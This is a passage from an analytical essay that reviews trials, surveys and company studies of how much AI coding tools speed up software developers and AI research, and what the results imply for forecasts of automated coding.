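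One participant, the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, did nine tasks with AI allowed and ten without. With AI, a job he expected to take half an hour took more than four hours, and one he expected to take an hour took even longer. The AI's code repeatedly failed to match the style of neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking and correcting it. On the tasks without AI, he wrote code he knew well with no distractions. He recognised that his overruns proved little by themselves, because those jobs might have taken even longer by hand and he had misjudged how long tasks would take both with and without AI.

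Inexperience with AI doesn't appear to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons split an already small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one of them, so practice could still help modestly. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings.

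The finding is also narrow in scope. Becker and colleagues say it's compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for these same projects by itself, though it left out things such as documentation and tests.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks took, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and weeks of experience hardly changed their estimate of it.

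One possible reason for the gap is that people may mistake easier work for quicker work. The maintainer found it more fun to steer an agent through repetitive work than to write the code himself, although he didn't think it was faster. Some other developers also told METR that working with AI took less effort. Nobody has established that this is the cause. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial, told Davison that the study doesn't fully explain the gap.

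This error matters more than the 19% figure because most later evidence about productivity comes from asking people. The models in the trial are long out of date, but survey respondents may still make the same kind of mistake.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began another trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. It again used a coin toss to decide whether developers could use AI on each task. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

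In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results along with its reasons for distrusting them. The table converts them into coding speed-ups, using the formula:

Coding speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Coding speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning in late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
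| 47 new in late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals for late 2025 are consistent with no change. Some people nevertheless claimed online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, a reading that *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) rejects. The arithmetic is slightly off, since taking 18% less time means working 22% faster. The claim also ignores the 47 new developers, who made up most of the sample.

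The change since the earlier trial is harder to attribute to chance. The estimates of +19% and −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart, according to a rough calculation from their intervals that assumes they are independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they chose new tasks under different conditions, so better AI isn't the only possible cause.

Partly because of what participants said in conversation, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. A growing share of developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the sample lost many of the developers most enthusiastic about AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two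 hours but that would take him 20 by hand.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and the missing tasks, but the two changes happened together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the most tedious of these tasks, the average time for work without AI will be too low, and the trial will underestimate AI's benefit.

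Agents made working time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on a bug, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. She could reasonably report 10 minutes or 50. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers said that the quality of their finished work sometimes differed between the two arms of the trial, and that agents had led them to choose different kinds of tasks, so saving an hour may not add an hour's worth of value.

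### How much the missing tasks could hide

METR considers its estimates likely lower bounds on AI's effect for these developers. The size of any underestimate depends on how much work developers withheld and how much AI helps with that work. METR reports that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of work withheld could be much smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has work that would take 100 hours by hand. She withholds tasks that account for 40 of those hours, and AI would halve the time they take. She submits the other 60 hours' worth, on which AI saves 4%:

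- The submitted tasks take 60 × 0.96 = 57.6 hours with AI.
- The withheld tasks take 40 × 0.5 = 20 hours with AI.
- All the work takes 77.6 hours, so the overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 77.6, or about 1.29.

The trial would measure a speed-up of 1.04. If AI cut the withheld tasks to a tenth of their time, as in the example of the developer who avoided a 20-hour job, the overall speed-up would be about 1.62. Even if AI did them instantly, it couldn't exceed 1.74, because the submitted work would still take 57.6 hours. The speed-up could be larger only if she had withheld more than 40% of her work. The trial can't set a similar limit for the developers who refused to take part, because it has no data on them.

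In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of this bias in the data that METR released. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. Under those assumptions, TFD estimated a 20% reduction in task time, or a speed-up of 1.25 times.

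The pattern supports METR's concern, since AI seemed to help more on the kind of task that people withhold. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and meant the 20% as a generous illustration. The missing cases could still be more extreme than any in the sample, which would make 20% too low.

### Trials in which everyone uses AI

Returning to $150 an hour might bring some developers back, but the cost of a no-AI group rises as AI improves. At that rate, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $300 in the AI group and $3,000 in the no-AI group. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered randomizing by developer rather than by task, which would stop people withholding tasks but give them even more reason to refuse to join. Other researchers do without randomization. *Artificial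 Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), for example, compares 718 companies that adopted AI at different times.

Another solution is to give everyone AI but vary how good it is. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

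This compares two AI models, so it doesn't give the speed-up over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure would be 1.8. METR could compare each new model with the one before and link the results to track the growth in speed without asking anyone to give up AI. But errors would accumulate along the series, and someone would still need to measure the first model's speed-up over working without AI.

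A single task also can't represent a researcher's job, and making a script run faster suits AI well because each attempt can be timed immediately. METR describes its notes as less polished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research. The pilot is still the best recent evidence from a randomized trial that newer models help people work faster, and it avoids the refusals that damaged the late-2025 trial.

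*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) also avoided a no-AI group, partly because participants in such studies often use ChatGPT anyway. In this study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a variation on noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their code directly, and others a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

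The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features using only the chatbot, the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

The study tested students using an older model, so it can't show how much today's agents speed up professionals. It does show a drawback that METR's trials could miss. A trial that stops timing when a project merges a change would overstate the benefit if the developer needs an extra hour the next month to understand that change. How much this matters depends on whether a person has to understand the code later or an agent can maintain it.

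### Asking people, and reading their transcripts

METR has also tried methods that don't need a comparison group. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI multiplied the value they produced, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

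A respondent could give both answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on work that she would have done anyway and that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She spends the other 20 hours making charts and small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of manual work in 40 hours, a speed-up of 3. But without AI she would not have made most of the charts and tools. If they are worth only a quarter as much per hour of manual work as her other work, her total output is worth 60 hours of that other work, or 1.5 times what she could have produced without AI.

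Value is therefore closer to what matters for research speed, though people find it harder to estimate. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while a much higher share of its staff and their contacts did, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious.

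METR examined the seven respondents who had reported value gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had published the work in question, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. The developers in that trial believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but METR measured their speed at 0.84 times what it was without AI. The groups and questions differ, but people's beliefs about early 2025 clearly still don't match the measurement.

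A separate study by METR estimated how much time AI saved seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts they produced in January 2026. METR estimated the time each person spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work without AI. Dividing the second estimate by the first gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

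METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. The judge also tended to give longer estimates than people did. The transcripts leave out work done without Claude Code, such as meetings, so the numbers overstate the gain across a whole working day.

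The person who saved the most time ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged about 1 to 1.5. METR's trials may have understated what parallel agents can do, because participants worked mostly on one issue at a time. The gain could also come from many extra tasks of little value, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

AI companies have used cruder questions. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which reviewed the company's data, considered these low-effort answers very weak evidence.

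OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, the first answer implies that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is within the range of METR's value estimates. But the question was hypothetical, and a team that dropped its least important projects first would lose less than 40% of its output, which would make the multiplier smaller.

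### What the two forecasts implied

Machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, and economists gave METR nearly identical forecasts in 2025, equivalent to coding speed-ups of about 1.6 times. The forecasts didn't divide experts the way the timelines debate does, and the slowdown surprised both groups.

Neither the insider nor the generalist forecast includes a prediction of what a trial in early 2025 would find. A modest speed-up at that point would fit both gradual assistance through 2027 and a path towards automation that had only just begun. A slowdown is evidence against the insider forecast because it puts the starting point further back, but it is weak evidence because the models have changed so quickly since.

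The late-2025 results matter more, because forecasters extrapolate from the present speed-up. With a speed-up of 1.04 at the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's August formula gives an automated coder in about September 2029. With 1.29, the figure in the invented example of withheld tasks, it gives July 2028. With a speed-up below 1, it gives no date. Both 1.04 and 1.29 are compatible with METR's data, so the trials don't settle which one a forecaster should use. They also measured open-source developers, who may gain more or less from AI than engineers inside an AI company.

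The developers' refusals show that many programmers had come to value AI enough to turn down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing, but not that AI made them much faster. The developers in the early-2025 trial also believed that AI was helping them while it slowed them down, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent even though they felt that they understood their code less well. A developer might refuse to give up AI because it spares her tedious work.

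Both forecasts predicted that programmers would come to depend on AI, so the refusals barely help decide between them. The automated coder milestone requires a much stronger preference for AI, over *all* of a company's software engineers. The 40% of their teams that OpenAI's researchers would give up for three months is well short of that, though those teams include more than software engineers.

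The median respondent to METR's survey would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but employees don't receive most of the value of their work, and they knew that nobody would take the AI away. To make such preferences more informative, METR proposes asking employers as well and, with some probability, actually withdrawing people's access for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully. If AI makes a team's output 1.5 times as valuable, an employer who loses it for a month loses a third of that month's value, rising to nine-tenths if AI makes the output ten times as valuable. By the end of 2027, the price that employers demand for going without AI could differ enough between the two forecasts to help distinguish them. That price would also reflect the tasks that developers had kept out of METR's trial.

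## Checking whether faster coding yields more finished software

A programmer who codes twice as fast doesn't necessarily finish twice as much software, because AI may not speed up planning, review and release by the same amount.

### The bottleneck formula

If coding is a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the speed-up for the whole job is:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

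Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them coding. If AI makes coding five times as fast, those 30 hours become 6 and the other 70 don't change, so the feature takes 76 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.32 times. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.43 times.

People who expect larger gains reply that the 70 hours could shrink too. AI can also review code, run tests and draft plans, and companies can reorganise, for example by dropping approval steps that made sense when rewriting code was slow. If AI made the other work just 1.5 times as fast, the 70 hours would shrink to about 47 and the overall speed-up would be 1.9, more than unlimited coding speed alone could achieve.

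The other work can also take longer. If 10 of the 70 hours are code review, and AI-written code takes twice as long to review, the feature takes 86 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.16.

### Evidence from 718 companies

Chen and Stratton looked for these effects in ordinary companies. The August 2026 version of their paper uses about 300 million records of code changes, project tickets and calendar events from 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work.

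The companies adopted AI at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences design. Chen and Stratton take the change at a company after it adopts AI and subtract the change over the same months at companies that adopt it later or never. This removes the effect of anything that affects all the companies alike, such as a recession. The difference measures the effect of AI only if the adopters would otherwise have changed as much as the other companies. Chen and Stratton find that plausible because the time companies spend on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects varies for reasons largely unrelated to growth. But if companies with ambitious plans hurried their approvals, the estimates would be too high.

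Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier assistants had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. These are averages for whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the tools.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a ticket-tracking system, where an issue closes once the code is in use. They also counted resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. Neither count rose significantly, and for agents the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Engineers might have been resolving bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

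Code review offset some of the gain. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Companies didn't noticeably cut staff. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but engineering jobs could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged per person. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

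Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew over the following months.

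Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study is better evidence that AI raised output than of the size of the increase. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They also regard their own results as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies offer such favourable conditions.

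The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't meeting the target by splitting one change into several. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown that METR measured in mature projects.

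Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company gave much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

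About a third of pull requests therefore had no human review. This is close to the strict share of code that no human edits or reads, at a company outside the small group that builds the leading AI models. The company's rough measures of quality held up fairly well. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed roughly flat. But neither measure would reveal security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the merge rate is a weaker sign of quality once reviewers approve changes more readily.

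This company widened its bottleneck by changing how it worked, as the reply to the formula suggests companies can. The change also cost money, with monthly spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. But pull requests are an intermediate product, and He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the extra code helped customers.

Public projects also vary in how much human review they give. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how projects treat AI-written code. For people who run fleets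 of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests that humans wrote with AI without explicit review. Projects also approved these changes faster from people with little ownership of the code than from core members, the opposite of the pattern for changes that humans wrote alone. So review limits output only where a project requires it, and some projects may be gaining speed by accepting unmeasured risks.

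### From code to releases and users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as far as the release of new versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They then compared how the output of the two changed over the next 30 weeks. The table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30:

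| Weekly output | Autocompletion | Agents supervised by a developer | All tools, including agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

This design isn't randomized either, and people may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues made the same comparison for two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but rose 23% after they adopted Docker, a packaging tool that may itself save time. Even if all of the 23% rise were bias, most of the 109% rise from supervised agents would remain.

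The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The least active developers gained most, so the figure doesn't mean that the group's combined output nearly tripled. Release counts can miss an increase in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much in each one without publishing more often. Chen and Stratton's result is harder to dismiss because they checked the size of issues.

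Demirer and colleagues account for the shrinking gains with a more general version of the bottleneck formula. If AI multiplies output at one stage by G, it multiplies output at the next stage by:

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more input from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes the bottleneck formula, with θ in place of f and G in place of s. The autocompletion results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

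With those values, multiplying lines of code by 3.28, as autocompletion did, raises releases five stages later by about 9%. Unlimited code would also raise them by only about 9%, because the later stages are already almost the only constraint. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must have helped with some of the later stages too. But the model is deliberately simple and leaves out the extra reviewing developers could do with the time they save on coding, so its 9% limit is probably too low.

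App store data can show whether people use the extra software. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play ended. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, estimated from the number of ratings or downloads, was flat or falling in all three stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

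The number of apps that found some users could still have grown. If the 86% held for April 2026, about 14,000 of that month's new apps would reach ten ratings, compared with 8,400 in an earlier month with 40,000 new apps. Total downloads are also a poor measure of what programmers produce, since people have limited time for apps and may never find a good new one. These counts have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the growth AI caused. They also omit software that companies sell to other businesses or write for themselves.

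### Developers' own estimates

In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI, and engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

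AI probably didn't become much less useful in a year when better models came out. A change in Atlassian's question or in who answered it could cause a drop this large, so the comparison deserves little weight unless both stayed the same.

The earlier figure also looks too high. Coding took up only about 4 to 12 hours of a 40-hour week in the Microsoft and SAP studies. To save the ten hours that 68% of developers reported, AI would have had to eliminate nearly all of that coding or a good deal of other work. Some of the fall could come from people correcting an overestimate like the one METR found in its first trial.

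### How each side can read the results

So far, the results for finished software fit the generalist forecast better. In early 2026 AI was helping people write much more code, but companies were completing at most slightly more projects, partly because human review slowed them down. This is modest evidence, because someone with the insider forecast could also have expected output to lag at that point. Suppose an observer thinks a rise of less than 12% in finished work by March 2026 had an 80% chance under the generalist forecast and a 60% chance under the insider one. Seeing a rise that small would lower her probability for the insider forecast from 25% to 20%.

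Someone who holds the insider forecast can answer that the studies ended too early. Widely used coding agents date only from early 2025, so hardly any company in Chen and Stratton's data could have used one for much more than a year. In one analysis by He and colleagues, the gain reached a doubling only after about nine months of use.

Older models are another possible reason for the weak results. Among people who took up Claude Code soon after its release, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits levelled off during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. That suggests better models caused the increase, since practice alone would probably have raised output more steadily. At their company, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice, because each new model arrived while developers were also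 using AI more.

The argument from delay supports the insider forecast only if the delay is short. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after the companies had reorganised their work and trained people in new skills. If AI takes that long to raise productivity, the generalist forecast will be right about 2027 whatever the models can do.

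Weak growth in output also can't refute the narrowest version of the insider forecast, because the formula shows that AI could do all of a company's coding while output rose by only 43%. Slow growth is stronger evidence against claims of an automated coder, which has to be worth more to a company than all its software engineers, and against claims that automated coding would greatly speed up AI research. The AI companies' own output is a better guide to research speed, since they have the newest models and the strongest reasons to reorganise their work around them.

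Measuring finished, working software per hour of human work would settle the question for ordinary companies. Researchers could build on Chen and Stratton's method by estimating how long each completed feature or fix would have taken engineers before AI. They would count only work that customers were still using after, say, six months, and divide the total estimated hours by all the hours people actually spent on planning, coding, review and repairs. Randomly choosing which teams get new agents first would make the comparison more reliable than any of these studies, at least until the other teams got them too.

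The formula also helps set a threshold. Even on the wide definition that puts coding at 60% of the work, output per hour can't rise above 2.5 times its old level unless AI speeds up something else. If ordinary software companies were producing three times as much per hour of human work by the end of 2027, faster coding alone couldn't explain it, and that would be strong evidence against the generalist forecast.

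## Measuring automation inside the AI companies and its effect on research speed

People who hold the insider forecast expect automation to appear first inside the AI companies and to speed up AI research there. These companies get the newest models before their customers do and can run far more agents per employee. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It judged that evidence too thin to measure or forecast the trend.

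The first expectation looks right so far. Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% at the 718 companies in Chen and Stratton's study. At Anthropic, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, but even a much smaller gain would put the company well ahead of ordinary ones. The second expectation is harder to test, because a company can write a lot of code without improving its AI any faster.

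### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how far Claude has taken over different research tasks. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch also wrote a detailed list of the tasks in AI research, because the standard American database of occupations describes them too broadly to track their automation.

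At level 3 on the scale, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involved. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

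Anthropic made these ratings with its own models. If they overrate Claude, both figures are too high, though a constant bias wouldn't explain most of the rise. A larger problem is that the index counts tasks that reach level 4. If a lot of the work was just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised much of it to level 4.

That makes the index risky to extrapolate. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor), Benjamin Todd extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast rests on only six months of data, and the tasks humans still do are probably the hardest to automate.

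OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. The agent total counts failed and duplicated work the same as successful work, so it doesn't mean researchers got four times as much done.

The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking a related quantity, the share of research spending that goes to capital (such as computing power) rather than people. They argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies automate. A rising capital share would suggest that a company was relying more on machines, though it could also rise just because experiments had become more expensive.

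When OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, it also reported that, over the previous six months, people had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of the intern as working under human direction. But if researchers have to check in on half-day tasks, they can't leave the agent to work alone for a month.

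OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research phase, using Epoch's list. Agents did more work in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text they produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI separately says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

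One piece of OpenAI's evidence comes from researchers' behavior rather than their opinions of AI. Researchers are posting less in a main internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Agents have probably taken over much of this troubleshooting, but nobody has reported how many hours that saves.

### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

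Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI progress is about to explode, thinks the company data undermine the forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's data as showing that its agents' 80% horizon on real research tasks wasn't growing. In November he wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that newer data showed the horizon growing from June to October, but far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. He also cites internal Google data that he thinks point the same way.

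His explanation is that benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. That fits the difference between SWE-bench scores and maintainers' decisions. But the tasks inside a company also change as its agents improve. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work, so a four-hour task in October may have been harder to specify than a four-hour task in June. An agent could therefore improve a good deal without succeeding more often.

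Anthropic's figures show much faster improvement. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without correction, but another copy of Claude judged this. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because he thinks the company hasn't released enough detail. His case is therefore strongest for OpenAI, and it can't establish that automation is moving slowly at Anthropic, which reports the largest gains.

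### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff do if they write eight times as much code. He made the pessimistic assumption that AI helps only with code.

Kwa starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues:

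Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, so the researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code multiplies output by only about 1.41, because the amount of thinking stays the same.

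This formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. With a lower σ, a researcher who has plenty of code but few ideas gains little from more code. With a higher σ, she can make up for a shortage of ideas by trying everything. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range. The table applies three of his results to a 40-hour week that used to include 20 hours of coding:

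| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Hours coding now | Hours on other work now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

The uplift barely differs between the three researchers because each has to produce eight times as much code. When code is a poor substitute for other work, a researcher spends the time she saves on that other work. To write eight times as much code in the seven hours she still spends coding, she needs AI to make her about 23 times as fast, and that speed-up offsets the low value of the extra code. When code is a good substitute, she spends nearly the whole week coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

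The two effects cancel almost exactly only when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (*e*²), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If the company were merging 20 times as much code, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps growing.

The bottleneck formula for finished software assumes the extreme case, in which σ is zero and code can't replace other work at all. A researcher who had spent half her time coding could then at most double her output of both code and other work, so an eightfold rise in useful code would be impossible. Either the bottleneck isn't that strict at Anthropic, or a lot of the new code isn't useful.

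The uplift depends much more on the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa chose one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is very unsure about it. Producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.83 if the share was 29%, as in the SAP study, and 3.48 if it was 60%. AI researchers may well spend a larger share of their time coding than SAP's developers do, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure that would settle this.

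Kwa also considered that AI might speed up routine code more than important code. In this version, if AI makes routine code eight times as fast to write, it makes important code only twice as fast. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 for mixes of the two that he considers plausible.

### Wordy code and barely useful code

Kwa's calculation treats a line written in 2026 as equal to a line written in 2023. METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, gives a reason to doubt this. Their pull requests added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, correcting for this reduces its eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version that distinguishes routine from important code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

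Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two of the growth in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier. So most of the later growth, from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, is probably functional code.

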